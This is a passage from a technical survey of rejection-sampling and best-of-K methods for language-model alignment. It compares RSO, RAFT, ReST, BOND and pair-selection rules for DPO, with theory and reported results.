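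However, human raters and the AI judge disagreed about where the gain came from. On TL;DR, the raters scored reference samples below human pairs on both measures, while the AI judge had scored them slightly above. By human judgement, the rejection step therefore supplied all of the improvement on TL;DR and also made up for the drop from reference samples. On HH, ratings rose by 0.17 with reference samples and by a further 0.16 with rejection sampling, whereas the AI judge had found a gain eleven times as large from reference samples as from rejection sampling. The normalised hinge loss gave the same reversal on TL;DR, but on HH its ratings rose by 0.23 and then by only 0.04, much closer to the AI judge's split. Human raters thus give the rejection step more credit than the AI judge does, at least for summaries, but the size of its contribution on dialogue is uncertain.

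### More candidates, or better selection?

RSO chose from 64 candidates, while the reference-sample runs generated only eight, so part of the gain credited to rejection sampling could come from the larger pool. The team examined this on TL;DR, with the logistic loss, by varying the number of responses and the pairing scheme.

| Responses used for pairing | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Ranking-model win rate | AI-judge win rate |
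|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the reference policy | First round | 4 | 88.6 | 68.5 |
| 8 from the reference policy | Tournament | 7 | 90.7 | 68.6 |
| 64 from the reference policy | First round | 32 | 88.9 | 68.8 |
| 64 from the reference policy | Tournament | 63 | 91.1 | 71.1 |
| 8 that RSO selected from 64 | First round | 4 | 92.4 | 71.9 |
| 8 that RSO selected from 64 | Tournament | 7 | 93.4 | 71.7 |

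Using all 64 reference samples in first-round pairs barely helps, even though it yields eight times as many pairs, so the number of pairs is less likely to explain the earlier gains on TL;DR. A tournament among the 64 raises the win rate to 71.1%, only 0.8 points below RSO. Its later rounds contain only winners of earlier rounds, so it also shifts the training data towards high rewards. Most of RSO's benefit on this task thus seems to come from generating many responses and emphasising the better ones. The evidence for the exact acceptance rule is the remaining 0.8 points and its advantage over keeping the top eight, which Liu and colleagues measured with the ranking model.

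The two methods take nearly the same amount of work to prepare training pairs. For each prompt, both generate 64 responses, and the tournament needs 63 comparisons where RSO needs 67. But the tournament produces 63 training pairs per prompt and RSO only four. If each pair is used once, RSO reaches a slightly better result with about a sixteenth of the training pairs. By this measure, the clearest saving in the RSO experiments is in training, since both methods generate the same number of responses.

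Running a tournament among RSO's own eight responses raised the win rate as measured by the ranking model, but not as measured by the AI judge. A later experiment, reported in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), may explain why. It used 200 responses per prompt and built DPO pairs from chosen positions in the reward distribution. Trained on well-separated pairs, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points better than with the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The win rate was only 34.6% when the preferred response lay two standard deviations above the average reward and the rejected one lay one above.

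The late rounds of a tournament produce many of these closely matched pairs, and RSO can too, because the responses it accepts tend to have high rewards. In the theory behind RSO, both responses should come from the target policy, but this result suggests that it is often more useful to pair a response with a clearly worse one.

### What the comparisons left out

The paper also tests RAFT and a similar method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). For ReST, the team rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and fine-tuned on every response that scored above 0.7. RAFT's win rate was 53.8% on TL;DR and 25.0% on HH, and ReST's was 34.4% on TL;DR and 15.6% on HH.

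Both methods are meant to run for several rounds, but Liu and colleagues ran each for only one. They considered this fair because RSO also ran once and could be repeated. The comparison is reasonable for a single round, but it doesn't establish that RSO would beat RAFT run for several rounds, as intended. Even with one round, RAFT slightly outperformed DPO on HH, by 25.0% to 24.0%.

None of the experiments varied the number of human labels. On each task, DPO trained directly on the full set of human comparisons and RSO's ranking model trained on the same set, so the results show that RSO produced a better policy from equal labels. To measure label efficiency, one would train the ranking model on, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons, run RSO with each version, and find where it matches DPO trained on all 93,000. The experiments don't show whether RSO could match DPO with half the labels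 or would need nearly all of them.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), appeared within months and compared RSO with DPO on HH prompts, using a 3-billion-parameter model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and also scored the final responses. RSO scored 2.25 on this reward and DPO 2.15, against 0.27 for a model fine-tuned on preferred responses. GPT-4 compared RSO's and DPO's responses to 100 of the prompts and gave RSO 36 wins, 30 losses and 34 ties. If the two methods were equally good, the 66 decided comparisons would split at least this unevenly about half the time. RSO's responses were also longer, with an average length of 275 against DPO's 241, and reward models often favour longer responses.

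The advantage was much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found on HH, probably because DPO's pairs in this test were already responses from a fine-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model. DPO therefore had fresh samples from the start, and RSO mainly added the rejection step, which had also contributed little on HH in the original experiments. The researchers also confirmed that RSO worked better when the constant in the sampler was larger than the one in the loss.

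In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared RSO with their own method, DoRA, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble human-preferred text. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on HH prompts with three different losses. DoRA had the higher win rate with two of them (58.5% to 54.0% and 57.5% to 56.0%) and RSO with the third (46.5% to 43.5%), although they describe RSO as consistently worse in the text. To save computing time, they generated eight candidates per prompt and kept four, so the sampler had little to choose from. The candidates also came from another model, Alpaca, although the acceptance formula requires candidates from the policy's own starting point. Zhu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is weak evidence of how RSO performs at full size.

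More recent work has tested the ingredient with the larger effect, fresh samples from the model being trained, and found that its value depends on the task and on the data it is compared with. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the DPO algorithm fixed and changed only the source of the pairs. A model's own samples helped mainly on tasks with objectively right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This seems inconsistent with the 15-point gain on HH, which is open-ended dialogue, although the HH comparison also changed the labels.

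In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral base model improved more when trained on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. A developer with access to good responses from a stronger model may therefore gain less from RSO's approach than the comparison with DPO on HH suggests. However, two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, did worse with outside pairs. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter one and found gains of at most 1.7 points, often none, whereas training on its own samples improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

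## RAFT: fine-tuning on the best of several responses

RAFT also trains a model on its own responses, but it uses single responses instead of pairs and depends on repeating the selection with the improved model. The one-round test by Liu and colleagues left that repetition out.

### The loop

Dong and colleagues start from a supervised fine-tuned model and repeat three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and generate K responses to each with the current model.
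2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, with the same next-token loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

Training stops when the reward no longer rises. In the language-model experiments, each batch had 2,048 prompts, and step 3 made two passes over the 2,048 kept responses.

RAFT starts from an objective with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Under this objective, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response. Searching all possible texts for that response is infeasible, so RAFT uses the best of K samples instead. Fine-tuning makes such responses more probable, so the next K samples come from a better distribution. Dong and colleagues preferred this to a fixed dataset, which would have to cover the optimal policy's responses from the start.

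The three steps can run one after another with a single model in memory, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually needs four. On eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes each, PPO ran out of memory with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while RAFT could have used a 13-billion-parameter one on the same GPUs.

RAFT separates generation from training, so one model can also train on another's selected responses. GPT-Neo-2.7B's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own selected responses, and to 0.74 when it trained on those of the larger LLaMA-7B.

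### K, temperature and the KL penalty

A larger K makes the selection stricter, and a higher sampling temperature makes the K responses more varied but worse on average. Both settings affect the average reward of the kept responses, which the model learns from in step 3. Dong and colleagues measured that reward for the starting model and compared it with the reward of a single response from the trained model.

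| K | Temperature | Best-of-K reward before training | Single-response reward after training | Share of distinct word pairs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.237 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.263 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 0.258 |

Before training, a single response scored 0.77 and the share of distinct word pairs was 0.250. Lower temperatures gave the first round much better responses to train on, but the final models' rewards differed by only 0.06. A temperature of 1.0 preserved the most variety, and raising K to 32 more than made up for its lower reward. Dong and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly and compensating with a larger K.

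The KL penalty is optional. It replaces the reward in step 2 with

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the current model. A response loses score if the current model has come to favour it far more than the reference policy did. At K = 8, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Fluency and variety hardly changed, which suggests that RAFT needs the penalty less than PPO does. The penalty also costs computing time, because both models have to evaluate every response.

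### Why the scale of the reward does not matter

Step 2 uses only the order of the rewards. Doubling them all, or applying any other increasing function, does not change which response is selected for each prompt, and step 3 treats all selected responses alike. PPO computes its updates from the reward values themselves, so developers often have to recentre or clip them. For PPO, Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every reward to bring the starting model's rewards near zero, an adjustment that cannot affect RAFT.

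Ranking responses within each prompt also removes the effect of any constant the reward model adds to all of that prompt's rewards. Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot determine this constant. In one test, the team added random noise to the rewards and, for a random fifth of the prompts, shifted all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount. PPO converged more slowly and to a lower true reward, while RAFT's results stayed close to those without noise.

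Ranking discards the size of reward differences, so a response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 3. With the KL penalty, however, the scale of the rewards does affect the ranking, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

### How much best-of-K can gain

Dong and colleagues use a standard bound to show how slowly the benefit of a larger K grows. If all rewards lie within a range of width B, the average reward of best-of-K exceeds the average of a single response by at most

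B·√(log K / 2).

Going from K = 8 to K = 32 quadruples the number of responses but raises this limit by only 29%. The formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for its actual value, because from K = 8 onwards it exceeds B, the full range of the reward, and no gain can be larger than that. A similar limit holds for rewards without a fixed range. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain grows at most like the square root of the KL divergence if very high rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

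The KL divergence of best-of-K from the reference policy has a simple formula. For a response y, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. To win, y must beat the other K − 1 draws, which happens with probability u^(K−1), and it can be any of the K draws. Best-of-K therefore multiplies the probability of y by K·u^(K−1). The logarithm of this factor is log K + (K − 1) log u, and the average of log u over winning responses is −1/K. This gives

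KL = log K − (K − 1)/K.

The derivation assumes that the K draws never repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. If the reference policy gives only two responses, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as K increases. For long texts, where exact repeats are rare, the bound is close to the true value. The paper also proves that best-of-K beats a single response from the reference policy at most K/(K + 1) of the time.

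| K | Average gain if rewards are normally distributed (standard deviations) | Bound on KL divergence | Highest win rate against one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 97% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |

### How close best-of-K comes to the target policy

RSO aims at the target policy, which by definition gives the highest average reward for its divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-K comes close to it. With normally distributed rewards, the target policy matches best-of-8's gain in average reward when β is 0.70 standard deviations, with a divergence of 1.01 compared with 1.20 for best-of-8. It matches best-of-32 when β is 0.48 standard deviations, with a divergence of 2.14 compared with 2.50. Choosing K is therefore roughly equivalent to choosing β. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar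 correspondence, with β shrinking approximately as 1/√(2 log K).

Best-of-K is even closer to optimal when the goal is win rate instead of average reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest possible win rate at each level of divergence. Best-of-K's win rate is less than one percentage point below that policy's at K = 2, and the gap is smaller at larger K.

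Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, checked the result for average reward on real models. Their starting point is that the logarithm of π_target/π_ref equals r/β minus a constant. Averaging this under the target policy, then under the reference policy, and subtracting gives an exact expression for the gain in average reward:

β·[KL(π_target‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_target)].

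They estimated the gain and the divergence by reweighting samples from the untrained model, so they could draw the whole curve of best possible trade-offs without training anything. On a safety task and on the TL;DR summaries, best-of-K stayed close to the curve. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO gained clearly less reward at the same divergence.

These results apply to answering with best-of-K, which requires generating K responses for every answer. RAFT tries to train the model to answer equally well with a single response, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it succeeds.

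### Why repeating beats raising K

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give an argument for repeating the selection. Suppose a model has learned to reproduce the best-of-K policy exactly. Taking the best of K responses from this model is the same as taking the best of K² from the original, and after M rounds the result is best-of-K^M. With K = 8, two rounds would match best-of-64 using 16 responses per prompt in total, and three rounds would match best-of-512 using 24.

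Their experiment with a T5 model on news summaries is consistent with this. When they trained the model towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 policy, improvement levelled off, and it did so sooner with fewer responses. Repeated rounds with two or four responses kept improving the model, with about the same reward at each level of divergence.

RAFT falls well short of perfectly imitating the responses it selects. One round of perfect imitation at K = 8 and temperature 1.0 would have produced a model with a reward of 2.48, the best-of-8 reward before training. The actual model reached 2.14 after more than a dozen rounds. The comparison is rough, because Dong and colleagues tested the finished model at a temperature of 0.7 and may have measured the two rewards on different prompts. Still, RAFT seems to need many of its rounds to make up for imperfect imitation.

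Repetition also lets the model drift further from the reference policy. The KL bound is 5.2 for best-of-512, and each further round at K = 8 would add about 2.1. Nothing in the basic loop limits this drift, so the choice of when to stop partly replaces β, which limits drift in the standard objective.

### The results on HH

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, and the HH dialogues. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the responses that people had preferred. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons and ran both RAFT and PPO starting from the fine-tuned model.

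| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

Both RAFT runs in the table used a temperature of 1.0. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the human-preferred responses to held-out prompts, so lower is better. RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO while raising perplexity less. The team presents the PPO run with a reward of 2.08 as its best baseline, presumably because of its lower perplexity. The PPO run with the weaker penalty scored 2.16, slightly above RAFT at K = 8. PPO also did better when the goal was to change the model only slightly, because the first RAFT rounds alter it considerably. RAFT had the better balance of reward and perplexity only above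 a reward of 1.85.

Seven people compared responses to 100 held-out prompts without knowing which model had written each response. They preferred RAFT at K = 32 over PPO with the stronger penalty by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, RAFT won by 44 to 32, with 24 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. GPT-4's ratings clearly favored RAFT over both PPO runs, 65 to 32 and 69 to 28.

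RAFT took from 5 hours at K = 8 to just over 7 hours at K = 32. The fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours. It used a KL weight of 0.01, so it is not one of the two PPO runs in the table.

The comparison has other weaknesses. To fit PPO into memory, the team trained it with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that learn while the original weights stay fixed, whereas RAFT changed all the weights. PPO might have scored higher with full training. The reward in the table comes from the same reward model that both methods trained against, so it measures how well each method optimised for that model's scores, not how good the responses were. Part of the dataset's test split was also used to train the reward model. The human votes don't depend on the reward model, but RAFT's responses were about a fifth longer than PPO's, and some raters may have favoured longer responses.

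### Counting the responses

The batch size, K and the number of rounds determine how many responses each RAFT run generated. Dong and colleagues report that RAFT converged in 15 to 18 rounds at K = 8 and in 10 to 12 rounds at K = 32, again at a temperature of 1.0.

| | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated per round | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Rounds | 15–18 | 10–12 |
| Responses generated in total | 246,000–295,000 | 655,000–786,000 |
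| Responses used for fine-tuning | 31,000–37,000 | 20,000–25,000 |
| Hours | 5 | 7.05 |
| Final reward | 2.14 | 2.29 |

At the midpoint of each range, the run at K = 32 generated 2.7 times as many responses as the run at K = 8 and fine-tuned on a third fewer. Its reward rose by 1.52 from the starting point, compared with 1.37 at K = 8. K = 8 was therefore more efficient in generation, with 90% of the improvement for 37% of the generated responses, while K = 32 was more efficient in training. The difference in hours is smaller because generating many responses in parallel is relatively fast.

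More rounds at K = 8 would probably not have closed the gap, since the reward had already stopped rising. A developer who wants the last 10% has to use the larger K, which means sampling more responses per prompt. People also preferred K = 32, though not strongly, by 40 to 24 with 36 ties.

Most of the advantage of a larger K disappeared in training. Before the first round, best-of-32 scored 0.95 higher than best-of-8, but the finished models differed by only 0.15. Like the RSO experiments, these did not vary the number of human comparisons, so they don't directly measure label efficiency.

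### Expert iteration, STaR and ReST

RAFT belongs to a family of methods that generate answers, select the good ones and train on them. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trace this family to expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017. Expert iteration combines a policy with a search procedure, originally Monte Carlo tree search, to find better moves than the policy would choose alone, then trains the policy to imitate them. In RAFT, the search consists of drawing K responses.

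The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from 2022, applied the idea to reasoning problems with known answers. The model writes one solution per problem, always taking the most probable next token, and trains on the solutions that reach the right answer. When it fails a problem, the model is given the correct answer and prompted for reasoning that leads to it. In preliminary experiments by Singh and colleagues, providing the answer this way produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. STaR restarts training from the original model in every round, while RAFT continues from the current one.

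*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST, which keeps every response whose reward exceeds a threshold. ReST generates one large set of responses and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the threshold each time, before generating a new set. Reusing the same responses for several training steps reduces the number that must be generated.

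A threshold, however, compares rewards across prompts. If the reward model scores all responses to one prompt highly, ReST may keep dozens of them and none for another prompt, while RAFT keeps exactly one response per prompt. This difference may help explain why ReST did much worse than RAFT in tests by Liu and colleagues, who applied one threshold to all prompts. Dong and colleagues considered a version of RAFT with the same weakness, which generates one response per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring share of the batch. They judged this version more sample-efficient, but only where rewards are comparable between prompts.

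### The reading as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues show that most of these methods are forms of expectation-maximisation, a classical procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. They treat success as a random event whose probability, for a response y, is proportional to f(r(x,y)), where f never decreases as the reward rises. To make success as likely as possible, the procedure alternates between two steps.

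The expectation step holds the current policy π_t fixed and gives more weight to its successful responses:

q(y|x) ∝ f(r(x,y))·π_t(y|x).

The maximisation step fits a new policy to these responses by ordinary weighted fine-tuning, maximising the average of log π(y|x) under q. The procedure maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and if both steps are exact, this bound never decreases from one round to the next.

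Setting f to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it gives a training step of ReST. Setting f to exp(r/β) makes q the formula for the target policy, with the current policy in place of the reference policy. Repeating this update M times from π_ref, without error, gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(M·r/β), which is the target policy for β/M. Repetition therefore sharpens the policy, as it does when it turns best-of-K into best-of-K^M.

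RAFT fits the scheme less well because its f changes from round to round. In the ideal case, a response's weight is u^(K−1), where u is the share of the current policy's responses that score lower. As the policy improves, u falls for the same response, so the guarantee for a fixed f does not apply.

The team's own version, ReST-EM, keeps all correct solutions and restarts from the base model each round. They tested it on competition mathematics and programming problems with Google's PaLM 2 models. Training on the models' own correct solutions improved results more than training on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the model overfitted to the few thousand training problems. Restarting did about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous model, and better on other tasks, which is a reason to doubt RAFT's choice to continue.

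### Distilling best-of-K into one model

Fine-tuning on best-of-K responses would reproduce the best-of-K policy if the data were unlimited, but it takes a lot of data to get close. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, on the best of eight responses for HH and TL;DR. The result was only marginally better than the reference model, and they call the approach data-inefficient.

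Their remedy is to use the worst of the eight responses as well. They proved that the best-of-K policy satisfies an exact relation between the two. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-K divided by its probability under the reference policy. On average, the value for the best response exceeds the value for the worst by

(K − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

which is 18.2 for K = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, trains the model towards this difference and adds the usual fine-tuning loss on the best response. Without that addition, the model can meet the target by making both responses less probable, as long as the worst falls further.

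BoNBoN came much closer to the best-of-eight policy than fine-tuning alone. At similar win rates, models trained with DPO and a related method, IPO, wrote responses up to nearly twice as long, while BoNBoN changed the length only slightly. The experiment treated an existing reward model's preferences as the true ones, so it does not show what happens when the reward is wrong.

Sessa and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of plain fine-tuning to its objective. Minimising KL(π_best-of-K‖π) penalises a model for missing responses that best-of-K would give but does less to remove bad ones, so the trained policy tends to stay too broad. BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) adds the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π_best-of-K), which penalises the model for giving responses that best-of-K seldom would. To compute this term, BOND estimates how each response ranks among samples from the reference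 policy. In the experiments on news summaries, weighting the two terms equally reduced both divergences.

The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains towards best-of-2. Each training step needs only three responses per prompt, one from the current model and two from a slowly updated copy of it. On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at any of four KL weights.

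### Use in published training recipes

Google used J-BOND to train several models released in 2024, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Meta had already fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-K responses in 2023, as Beirami and colleagues note. For Llama 3, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt with its latest chat model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. It then used these responses for supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO, and repeated the cycle several times.

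DeepSeek used selection between stages of reinforcement learning. A partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1 generated solutions to reasoning problems, and the developers kept about 600,000 good ones and fine-tuned the base model on these together with other data. They selected solutions mostly by whether the answer was correct, not by human preferences. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats RAFT and "rejection sampling fine-tuning" as names for the same algorithm in this setting. It also tests RAFT++, a variant that corrects for the model changing between generation and training.

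Selecting a single best attempt can reward luck. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) uses ReST to train groups of language models to decide when to answer a question and when to search for information. A model may guess correctly without searching, and fine-tuning on that attempt would teach it to guess. The researchers therefore first look for sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then pick the best attempt that follows one of them.

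Newer methods often combine selection with reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to choose promising beginnings of solutions to programming problems. The model then writes new endings for them, and GRPO trains it on those endings instead of training it to imitate the selected solutions. Lambert's textbook, in its September 2026 edition, still gives rejection sampling its own chapter among the core post-training methods, alongside reinforcement learning and direct alignment methods such as DPO.

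## Other rules for choosing and weighting pairs

RAFT trains on the best response in each pool, and RSO accepts responses one at a time and pairs them afterwards. Other methods score the pool and then choose pairs from it. A pool of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six responses and 120 for 16. Weighting methods keep all the responses or pairs and give some more weight in the loss.

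### Best against worst

The simplest rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. This pair has the widest reward gap, so the reward model is least likely to have ranked it wrongly. Developers often use the rule with about five responses per prompt, and generating more does not reliably help. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way reached a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo.

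The problem lies in the rejected response. The researchers kept the best of 400 responses as the preferred one and varied the other:

| Reward of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest in the pool | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

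Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. The researchers suspect that the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses is an outlier that is too easy to tell apart from the best. In a related test with 200 responses per prompt, pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting.

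Their own rule pairs the best response in the whole pool with the lowest of five random ones. They use that lowest response to approximate one two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards were normally distributed, it would be only 1.16 standard deviations below on average, but judging by the table's figures, the difference hardly matters. With this rule, win rates rose for four models as the pool grew from five to 200 responses, though one model's rate dropped slightly at the end.

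Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, explain why the preferred response usually matters more. Suppose preferred responses come from a distribution π_w and rejected ones, independently, from π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·(π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

If the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference policy and β = 1, this is π_w. Training on pairs of the best of K and a random response would then move the model toward the best-of-K policy, which one round of RAFT also imitates. Changing π_l only where π_w is small makes little difference, because the ratio stays close to zero there.

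To test this, the team used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected. In a separate comparison with identical preferred responses, widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Rejecting the worst response worked best here, which is compatible with the earlier result because the lowest of five is rarely an extreme outlier.

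### Large gaps and small gaps

Best-against-worst yields one pair per prompt. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, instead keep every pair whose reward gap is large enough, using the condition

σ((r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))/τ) > η.

At τ = 1, a threshold of η = 0.85 requires a gap above 1.73. "RS" stands for rejection sampling, but each pair passes or fails deterministically.

The team used a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to generate 16 responses to each of 10,300 HH prompts, then trained the model with DPO on the selected pairs. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench, which scores responses from 1 to 10, and on 300 AlpacaEval questions.

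| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

At η = 0.90, RS-DPO's win rate was 1.3 points above best-against-worst, about half the standard error of either figure. When the team cut RS-DPO's data to 10,300 pairs, its MT-Bench score was 5.37, almost the same as the 5.34 for best-against-worst. RS-DPO's main advantage therefore seems to be that it extracts more training pairs from the same responses. But more pairs do not always help. On prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, lowering η from 0.85 to 0.80 doubled the number of pairs and reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

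Unlike best-against-worst pairing, the threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. For the same WebGPT prompts at η = 0.90, 12,611 pairs passed the threshold with one reward model, but only 3,449 passed with another, trained on less data, because its scores were less spread out. Anyone who changes the reward model therefore has to tune η again. Prompts with widely spread rewards can also contribute dozens of pairs while others contribute none.

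Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping roughly the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They select from existing labelled datasets and measure the gap with a model already trained with DPO, as the difference in β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) between the two responses. They argue that the DPO loss produces larger updates for pairs that the model can barely separate. Training on the selected tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

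The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. In RS-DPO, the same reward model measures the gap and supplies the label, so a small gap means an unreliable label. Qi and colleagues start with labels from people or other models, so a pair that is hard for the selecting model may provide new information. But some of these pairs may be mislabeled, because the rule also keeps pairs where the selecting model's ranking contradicts the label.

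### West-of-N: pairs for the reward model

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) use best-against-worst pairs to train the reward model instead of the policy. They train a preference model on human comparisons, generate 64 responses to each new prompt, and find the best and worst with a knockout tournament. They then train a new reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and these pseudo-labelled pairs.

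The new labels come from a model trained on the old ones. The team defends this apparent circularity by arguing that the model makes few mistakes on its most confident pairs. Suppose its estimated preference probability is never wrong by more than ε. The model may then overestimate the selected pair by up to ε and underestimate the clearest pair available by up to ε. Since the selected pair has the highest estimate, its true probability is at most 2ε below the clearest pair's. As the pool grows, the true probability that the "best" response beats the "worst" is therefore at least 1 − 2ε.

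The proof assumes that people would be certain about the clearest pair and that the error bound ε holds for every pair, including those the model judges least accurately. Searching a large pool for extremes may well turn up such pairs, though Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 responses.

They tested the method on TL;DR summaries, training the first model on half of the human comparisons and generating pairs for the prompts in the other half. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and used a separate judge, trained on held-out human comparisons, to measure how often that choice beat a single response.

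| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human choices | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pseudo-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only best-against-worst improved both measures. Across the datasets, it helped about as much as adding the other half of the human comparisons, or more. This is direct evidence of label efficiency, which the RSO and RAFT experiments did not measure. The gains were smaller where the first model was less accurate.

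Keeping only the most confidently labeled of these pairs helped further. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that the same kind of filtering made a reward model worse when people supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs can be useful if humans label them, which fits the contrast between RS-DPO and the small-gap rule.

### Ada-RS: random acceptance of pairs

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply an acceptance test like RSO's to whole pairs. Adaptive Rejection Sampling (Ada-RS) accepts a pair with probability

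exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β_rs),

where Δ is the higher reward minus the lower, Δ_max is the widest gap in the pool, and β_rs controls how strict the test is. (The printed pseudocode subtracts rewards in the order the responses are listed, so one has to sort the pool from highest to lowest reward first.)

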